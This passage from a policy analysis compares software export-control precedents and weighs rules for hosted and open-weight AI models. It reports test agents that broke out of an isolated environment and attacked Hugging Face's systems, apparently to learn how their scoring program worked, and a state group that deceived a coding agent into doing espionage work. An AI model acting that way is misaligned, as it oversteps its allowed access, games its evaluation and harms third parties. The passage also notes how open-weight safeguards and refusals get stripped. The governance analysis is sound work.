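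This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order because the export is the shipment or transfer of the chips, so the rule does not depend on treating remote use as an export. The rental customer is part of the chips' end use, and BIS has long regulated the end use of physical goods.

The rule applies whether a customer trains a dangerous system or simulates car crashes, and it sets no standard for models. Its threshold is also largely unrelated to the one in 4E091, since 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed assumed earlier.

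The rule can affect model companies indirectly. According to BIS's explanation, it also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. But an American company that answers Chinese users' prompts from chips in Virginia exports no chips, so the rule does not cover it. The rule also deleted entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for the weights of general AI models.

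### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that the House passed in January 2026 would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. It was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown's lawyers both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

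If it became law, the act would remove the strongest objection to an order like the one against Anthropic, which is that using a hosted model is not an export. It would not specify which models officials should restrict, or entitle a developer to see the evidence against it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a separate framework for advanced AI, with standards and a defined process. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process.

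### European practice

The EU's control list has no equivalent of 4E091. An AI model needs a licence only if a catch-all applies or if it fits an existing entry, for example because it was specially designed for a listed military or surveillance product. According to SIPRI, the catch-alls cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Software that is generally available to the public is mostly exempt, as in the United States. SIPRI recommends adding entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. These entries would not cover general models.

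European authorities can also tell a company that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as BIS does with an "is informed" letter. But they must connect the item to a suspected end use, and a member state makes the decision. The European Commission responded to the June order by warning that American controls "should not be discriminatory".

The EU regulation counts making software available electronically to people outside the Union as an export. This plainly covers downloadable files, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a hosted model, whose users receive answers but not the software.

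EU law also has no general rule on deemed exports. An Indian engineer at an AI company in Paris can usually work with unpublished weights without an export licence. If she did the same job in San Francisco, her employer would have to consider whether showing her the weights counted as an export to India.

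## Why some controls held and others failed

Encryption programs, designs for printable guns, spyware and trading algorithms all cost almost nothing to copy, yet governments that tried to control them got very different results. The table compares eleven attempts.

| Rule | What it attached to | Who had to comply | Test separating good from bad | Exemption for legitimate users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
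| US encryption controls, to 2000 | Transfer abroad | Exporters | Mainly key length | Printed source code | Weak encryption in most products; strong programs available to anyone who looked |
| Order against *The Progressive*, 1979 | Publication | One magazine | Whether the article revealed nuclear weapon design | None | Lasted six months, until a newspaper printed similar information |
| Controls on gun files | Publication and distribution | Publishers | Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun | Licensed manufacturers (New Jersey) | One publisher screens customers; earlier copies still circulate |
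| Intrusion-software controls | Transfer of tools that deliver or control spyware | Exporters in participating states | Technical function; in the US also the customer and the system owner's consent | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response | In force in the US since 2022; NSO, based in Israel, stayed in business |
| Secondary copyright liability | Supplier's conduct | Suppliers of copying tools and services | Encouraging infringement, lacking lawful uses, or profiting from infringement the supplier could stop | Tools with substantial lawful uses | Courts stopped Napster and LimeWire; careful suppliers were hard to sue |
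| Section 1201 | Tools that break digital locks | Makers and suppliers | Main purpose, other uses or marketing | Many for users, few for toolmakers | Still in force; one site removed DeCSS while others offered it |
| Hacking-tool offences | The tool, the supplier's state of mind, or both | Anyone | Design purpose, or intent or belief | Authorised testing | Few prosecutions; some deterred research |
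| UK ban on generators of child abuse images | The tool | Anyone | Whether it is for use in making such images | Crime prevention; testers whom ministers authorise | Too new to judge |
| Trading rules | Operator's conduct | Brokers and trading firms | Preset limits on orders | None; orders within the limits go through | Smaller accidents where firms set the limits well |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Dealings with a listed program | Americans | Whether a transaction involved the program | Copying and publishing the code | Weekly deposits fell 74%, but the pools kept working |
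| Order on two Anthropic models | Access to hosted models | One company | User's nationality | Named partners and foreign staff, after two weeks | Models offline within hours; controls lifted after 18 days |

### Three meanings of success

People who say a control worked may mean that it reduced harm, that it slowed the spread of the technology, or that the firms it covered complied. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), which compares nuclear, biological and information technology, similarly separates preventing hostile use from controlling access, and adds safe handling as a goal. Compliance is only a means to these goals, but it is usually the easiest result to observe.

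American companies complied with the encryption controls by shipping versions with weak encryption. The controls probably also delayed strong encryption in browsers by several years. Whether they reduced harm depends on whose harm is counted, because the NSA could probably read more foreign traffic, but the same weak keys exposed companies and online shoppers.

A firm can also limit harm without fully complying. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of its trader's mistaken order, but regulators still fined the bank because those controls were inadequate. The trading rules were not meant to slow the spread of trading algorithms. Ron Fouchier, by contrast, complied fully by getting an export licence for his bird flu paper, but the licence kept none of the paper's contents secret.

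The fall in deposits shows that fewer people used the Tornado Cash mixer, but criminals may have moved to other services instead of laundering less money. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but no public evidence shows how much harm that prevented.

### Ease of copying

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the usual lesson of the encryption dispute is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. The gun files fit this explanation best, because people had copied them widely before the State Department acted.

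Encryption itself fits worst. Strong programs were as easy to copy as the gun files, yet the controls still shaped what most people used.

Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest for governments to control, followed by biological technology and then information technology. When she wrote, fifteen countries had plants for enriching or reprocessing nuclear fuel, while an estimated fifteen billion devices were connected to the internet. Her tables list 27 kinds of governance measure, of which biological technology had 25 and information technology had five. The number of measures is a poor guide to their effectiveness, since nuclear technology had fewer than biological technology, which she considers harder to govern.

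Ease of copying helps explain why governments control uranium better than software, though Harris also gives other reasons, including that cyberattacks had not directly killed anyone. It explains much less of the variation among the cases in the table, because nearly all of them involve things that are easy to copy.

### Parties nobody can avoid

A control may work better when the harmful act requires the cooperation of a few parties the regulator can identify. The trading rules are the best example, because traders need a broker and an exchange. Brokers also lose their own money when an algorithm fails, so their self-interest explains some of the rules' success.

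A control can fail even when only a few parties have to enforce it. A handful of companies assembled most of the blocks on Ethereum, but Tornado Cash users needed only one willing to include their transactions.

Commercial spyware fits this explanation worst. The leading vendors are few and well known, yet NSO's Pegasus stayed in use despite an American blacklisting and a court order. Part of the reason is that governments buy spyware, whereas financial regulators had no similar interest in keeping faulty trading programs running. In Harris's volume, Herbert Lin points out that governments have repeatedly found cyber weapons useful, especially for espionage, and that accepting limits would make them less useful.

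Control through a single supplier can also weaken over time. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the risk of being cut off drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Those governments probably had military and industrial motives too. Still, customers who fear losing access have a reason to pay for a substitute, even when the supplier is an ally.

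### Defining harmful use in advance

The US regulation of intrusion software best supports the idea that a rule needs a workable definition of harm. The 2015 draft relied on technical functions and was abandoned after criticism. The later rule, which included a condition about the system owner's permission and exemptions for defenders, took effect. Comparing these two versions provides better evidence than comparing unrelated fields, because the technology stayed much the same. The comparison explains why the rule became acceptable to industry, but it provides little evidence about whether spyware did less harm.

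The gun files fit this pattern least. New Jersey's test is clear enough for a jury to apply, but it did nothing to recover the copies already in circulation. A precise test can also measure the wrong thing, as the limit on encryption key length did.

Rules on tools tend to be blunt because they apply before anyone knows what a particular user will do, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) explain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Police investigating a crime can consider what the person did, so they are less likely to penalise honest users. Anderljung and Hazell nevertheless accept early restrictions where later measures are too weak, the possible harm is very large, or the restriction barely affects legitimate use. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack is so hard to defend against.

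### Tools that defenders need

Anderljung and Hazell also propose a way to weigh a restriction's effect on misuse against its effect on honest use. They multiply two ratios:

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse that the rule prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. (One sentence of their paper states this ratio upside down, but their formula has it this way round.)

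If the product is above 1, the rule prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits.

Suppose 1,000 people use a network scanner, 50 of them are intruders, and each intruder does ten times as much harm as an honest user does good. The value ratio is 500 / 950, or about 0.53. A ban that everyone obeyed would stop all use, so its targetedness would be 1 and the product would stay at 0.53. A vetting scheme that turned away 40 intruders and 95 honest users would stop 80% of misuse and 10% of legitimate use, so its targetedness would be 8 and the product about 4.2. In practice, intruders are less likely than honest users to obey a ban, so its targetedness would fall below 1. Real figures for the formula are hard to find.

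Of the actual cases, the hacking-tool offences fit this explanation best. Germany's section 202c was loosely worded and deterred some security work. The Constitutional Court later interpreted it narrowly enough to exclude dual-use tools.

Section 1201, the American ban on tools for breaking digital locks, fits the pattern least well. Security researchers and film lecturers have lawful reasons to break those locks, but Congress has kept the ban on supplying the tools since 1998. Political influence may explain the difference. Large security companies organised against the intrusion-software draft, while lecturers who want a clip from a DVD face film studios with much more money at stake.

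### Famous failures and quiet successes

People who collect precedents tend to find the disputes that were written about. Encryption and intrusion software are well-known entries on the Commerce Control List because companies and researchers fought over them. An entry that exporters quietly obeyed for thirty years probably left few court cases for historians to study.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember failures of arms control but forget technologies that nobody built, so they underestimate how often restraint succeeds. For example, states pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He also writes that investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

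Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Such a list can have the opposite bias, because some abandoned technologies didn't work well enough. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers preferring petrol cars, which they saw as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries could also explain much of it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommends studying past successes as well as poor regulation. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, matched recent failures of AI governance with older ones in fields such as finance and public health. One model had the right type of failure among its top two choices about 80% of the time, which is evidence that failures recur in similar forms. But failures alone can't show what made other rules work, so learning how to prevent them also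 requires studying cases where the same pressures existed and the rule held.

### What would have happened without the rule

We can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without encryption controls, so it is hard to tell what the controls caused. Hatz (2025) found the same problem in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of those works notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and another warns about relying on a single case and a biased record. Hatz thinks precedents are still useful for supplying concepts, warning against past mistakes and widening the range of policies considered. Precedents can serve these purposes even when two technologies aren't closely alike, but such uses can't establish that a rule caused a result.

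Some scholars ask the same questions of every case, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient facts. *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* applies one decision framework to fourteen technologies. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five international agreements by purpose, powers, structure and non-compliance. They conclude that verification is essential, because the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can inspect sites while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Two of their own examples complicate this conclusion, because the first public warning came from people outside the inspection system. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, which inspectors then helped to confirm, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

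*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends case comparison as a standard method in economics, law and public health. It draws on the history of tobacco and oil companies but cautions that AI developers may not share their motives or follow the same path. Harris is more cautious about causes, writing of biological controls that "direct links cannot be drawn between specific measures and outcomes", though she expects most observers to agree that the measures together have helped.

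American scientists feared that stricter rules on dangerous pathogens after 2001 would drive people out of the field. A 2010 study of papers on anthrax and Ebola, which Harris cites, found instead that American authors had become more likely to start such work, even after allowing for increased funding. The scientists' complaint about cost had some basis, because the number of papers per million dollars fell by a factor of two to five.

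The best available comparisons for software are partial, because other causes also affected outcomes while the encryption controls and the Tornado Cash sanctions were in place. Technical controls can be easier to assess. A spam filter's operator can count the messages it stops, but an export official can't count the programs that people never wrote or sent because of the rules. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering.

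### Findings for software in general

Eleven cases are too few to separate four overlapping explanations statistically, but they do support some conditional conclusions.

Once a program is published, governments can do little to stop its spread if people can run it without the supplier's help. The gun files and Tornado Cash both support this. Officials can still make such a program less convenient to find or use, which deters some people.

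When most people use whatever software a few suppliers ship, regulating those suppliers can change what most people use, even if determined users find alternatives. The evidence for this comes mainly from encryption, where the rule also weakened protection for people it was not meant to affect.

Limits on conduct can reduce harm without inspecting the code if the harmful act has to go through an intermediary that the law can reach and users can't bypass. The evidence comes from finance, where the intermediary often bears the losses, so the same limits may work less well where the harm falls on strangers.

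When attackers and defenders need the same program, a rule based on permission or purpose restricts fewer defenders than one based on a technical description. But officials then need evidence of what people intended or were allowed to do, which is harder to obtain than a copy of the program. A technical limit avoids that problem, though officials have to keep updating it as computers improve.

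## What the precedents imply for hosted and open-weight models

Suppose a company in California trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Given a program's code, the model can find a flaw, write an exploit and draft the repair. The company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights. The earlier cases suggest different rules for these two options.

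### The hosted release

Unlike Sony after it sold a Betamax, a company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, give them different levels of access, monitor their requests, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. It can also change the safeguards when it learns something new. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they were adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop customers from using them to develop new attacks of this kind.

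Monitoring has limits, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the requests passed through its servers, but a few intrusions succeeded before it could stop them.

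Whether a cybersecurity request is legitimate depends largely on whether the target system's owner has agreed, as in the American export exception for cybersecurity tools. A provider can't learn this from a prompt, so AI companies have started checking customers as well as prompts.

### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI introduced identity checks for security researchers in February 2026. By April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to an early version of Mythos, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI still decides which applicants to approve, although one of its officials told CNN that the company should not be among the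 "sole determinants of who gets access" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

Both companies now offer several tiers. In August, OpenAI split its programme, Daybreak, in two, when many defenders were finding that models refused legitimate requests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). The table draws on OpenAI's help page and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as they stood around the start of December 2026.

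| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Identity and trust checks |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | Separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Identity checks and secure logins |
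| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users; background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |

An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement is close to the consent condition in the export exception, though Anthropic mostly has to trust the team's confirmation. OpenAI forbids members from using Daybreak to serve their own customers. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

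Monitoring can conflict with a defender's need for secrecy. A bank that asks a model to examine its payment system may not want another company to store a list of the system's unrepaired flaws. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organisations for internal work.

These programmes resemble a licensing system run by the companies. They should restrict fewer honest users than a ban would, because verified testers can get help that the model refuses to give unverified users. But applicants whom a company rejects do not get the safeguards that courts expect of a government licence. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

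### What remains after publication

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer change or stop what it has released, just as the Tornado Cash developers could not change or stop the pools after giving up control of them. Its most important decisions therefore come before publication, when it can test the model, or offer hosted access first and see how people misuse it.

It could also try to make the model worse at harmful tasks. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of removing sexual and violent images from an image model's training data. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model something it had never learned. Limiting ability this way is much less practical for a model that finds software flaws, since defenders need the same ability.

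Other safeguards are weak once people have the weights. Users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Users can also train away a model's refusals, because the underlying ability is still there.

Courts can still consider why the company released the model. If the company advertised it as a way into other people's networks, prosecutors could use the advertisement to show criminal intent, much as the film studios used Grokster's conduct to show inducement. If the company honestly presented the model as a tool for defenders, its position would be much like that of someone who publishes a network scanner. Users who break into systems commit the same crime whether the model is hosted or open-weight, but with an open-weight model, investigators have to find them without a provider's logs.

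Some users of open weights still depend on other companies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need at least eighteen of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them in memory. Many users will rent chips or pay someone else to host the model. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that rent out computing power could extend the customer checks they already make under export law. But a user turned away by one supplier can try another, and someone with a smaller model may not need a supplier.

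### How long a hosted model stays ahead

Keeping weights private helps only while others can't get an equally capable model. A graduate student could write an encryption program in the 1990s, but developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that do it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them. Regulators acting at the training stage therefore have only a few companies to watch, which makes AI easier to control than encryption was.

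Open-weight developers have stayed fairly close behind the best closed models, however. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures measure how long ago the best closed models had similar abilities, not how much more capable closed models are today.

The British institute and its American counterpart also compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models that month. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results.

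| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions into that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but even one complete intrusion matters when anyone can run the model repeatedly. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same network. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have had less help from them than the table suggests.

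Developers may also shorten the lag by copying a leading model's abilities through distillation. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, so each account could look like a busy customer. The accusation comes from a competitor and does not establish how much the exchanges improved Alibaba's models. OpenAI suspended users connected with Alibaba over similar suspicions. A restricted Chinese company may also be able to avoid customer checks legally by buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

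If open-weight models lag hosted ones by about six months, a hosted release gives defenders about that long to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable open-weight model. That time helps less if repairs are slow, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Knight's trading program did enormous unintended damage by repeating instructions that a programmer had written. An AI agent, by contrast, can choose a harmful action that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

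In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

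Toolmaker liability does not fit this case well. Courts in the copyright cases asked whether a supplier meant its customers to break the law, but OpenAI was running the agents itself and had no customer. Many misuse-of-tools offences would also require prosecutors to show that someone at the company intended or expected a crime. Liability under an operator duty depends instead on whether the company tested the isolation, limited what the agents could reach, monitored them and could stop them quickly.

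The monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By comparison, the EU's trading rules require a firm's systems to raise an alert within five seconds.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about who was responsible, and an operator can be responsible for failing to contain an action even if it did not order it. But they go too far in saying that the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face.

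Rules for AI agents would have to go further than the trading rules by requiring controls that can withstand a capable attacker and that the agent cannot change. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Knight's program never searched for a way around the firm's capital limit. The Market Access Rule offers a partial model, because it keeps a broker's limits under the broker's exclusive control even when a customer's program sends the orders.

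Limits on agents are also harder to define. A broker's system can reject any order above $50 million, but a web request that steals a password may look much like one that checks a delivery date. An operator may therefore have to limit which systems an agent can contact.

When a customer uses a hosted agent, both the provider and the customer could have duties. The provider can monitor and stop the agent, while the customer chooses the task and supplies the passwords. Finance already divides responsibility this way, since brokers must check their customers' orders as well as their own. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machines, they are the only operator. A regulator can easily find a bank that runs its own agent, but not a hobbyist, who can connect one to the internet without going through an intermediary like a broker.

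Duties on operators therefore fit accidents better than toolmaker liability does. Toolmaker liability is still useful when a company deliberately helps a customer attack someone or sells a model for that purpose.

### The White House accord and legal audits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that borrows heavily from financial regulation. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe:

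- internal controls on its models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others.

The first layer directly addresses incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

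In December the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance, also by 31 January.

The accord is voluntary, and it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and set itself an easy standard. Before Knight's failure, its staff confirmed that its existing controls worked but didn't ask which ones were missing. An AI auditor with narrow instructions could make the same mistake. According to the accord itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps".

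Voluntary testing also depends on companies continuing to cooperate. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute was unlikely to get access to new models from either company. This would have been the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Legislators in Illinois and the EU have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit hosted models much better than weights people have already downloaded.

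### Should developers need a licence before release?

The best argument for licensing is that evidence of an open-weight model's dangers may emerge only after copies have spread. Medicines already need approval before sale, but a closer precedent is the technical review of up to thirty days in the January 2000 encryption rule.

The United States now has a voluntary version of such a review. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that an executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but said this "kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

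Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the comparison with medicines. A drug's maker rarely does anything that makes the drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but the provider of a hosted model can make it riskier by connecting it to new tools or weakening a filter. This is a good reason not to rely on a single approval for hosted models. It applies less to published weights, which the developer can no longer change, although users may make the model more capable by adding tools or giving it more time to work on a problem.

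A licensing law also has to define which models need a licence. California's SB 1047, a safety bill vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans rather than licences, but it also had to define which models it covered. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly by using more computing power for each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

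Officials could instead require licences for models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size. But then a developer that didn't look for such abilities might not need a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would discourage companies from investigating their own models.

An American licensing requirement would not bind Moonshot either, so it could delay an American open-weight model while a similar Chinese one was already available. Licensing is most useful for publication, but that is also where a developer has the strongest claim that the government is imposing a prior restraint on speech.

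### Should the law regulate only use?

People who want to regulate only how models are used point out that the same model can repair one hospital's network and attack another's. Hacking laws already punish the attack. If the law goes no further, researchers can publish and experiment without asking permission, and officials don't have to decide which models are dangerous. The *Sony* ruling on video recorders is a helpful precedent for this approach.

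However, a law against deliberate misuse does little about an agent that causes harm during a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive people may arise while a developer trains a model, and that users can seldom detect or correct it. Punishment also deters only people the police can find, so the threat of American prosecution does little to deter an intruder abroad who runs downloaded weights.

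Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on use can burden more people than rules on developers. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They imagine a small business having to write one because a social media algorithm decides who sees its job advertisement. They note that the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer could have had this problem. Their objection is fair against rules that require paperwork from ordinary users, but it hardly applies to a law that punishes break-ins.

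### Should the law regulate the developing company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers, whatever models they produce. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company's duties would cover its work as a whole, including how it protects technical secrets, screens staff and uses models internally. Such a law could have covered OpenAI's July test, which a licence requirement for public release would not have covered.

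Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change faster than officials can classify them. Under their approach, regulators would not have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. A company could report any dangerous abilities it had found at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase the risk. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from public disclosure to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

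A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But American banking and labour law can already treat connected companies as one, and regulators would have few developers to watch. The comparison with finance is weaker on enforcement, because an AI developer, unlike a broker, has no registration to lose unless the new law creates one.

The more serious objection is that smaller companies may also make dangerous models. The Californian company could spend less than $1 billion, especially if it built on someone else's open weights, and still publish a model that helps intruders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if many developers can make such models. They think strict limits on possessing or using the models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about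 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they expect that protection to depend partly on giving defenders access to the most advanced models.
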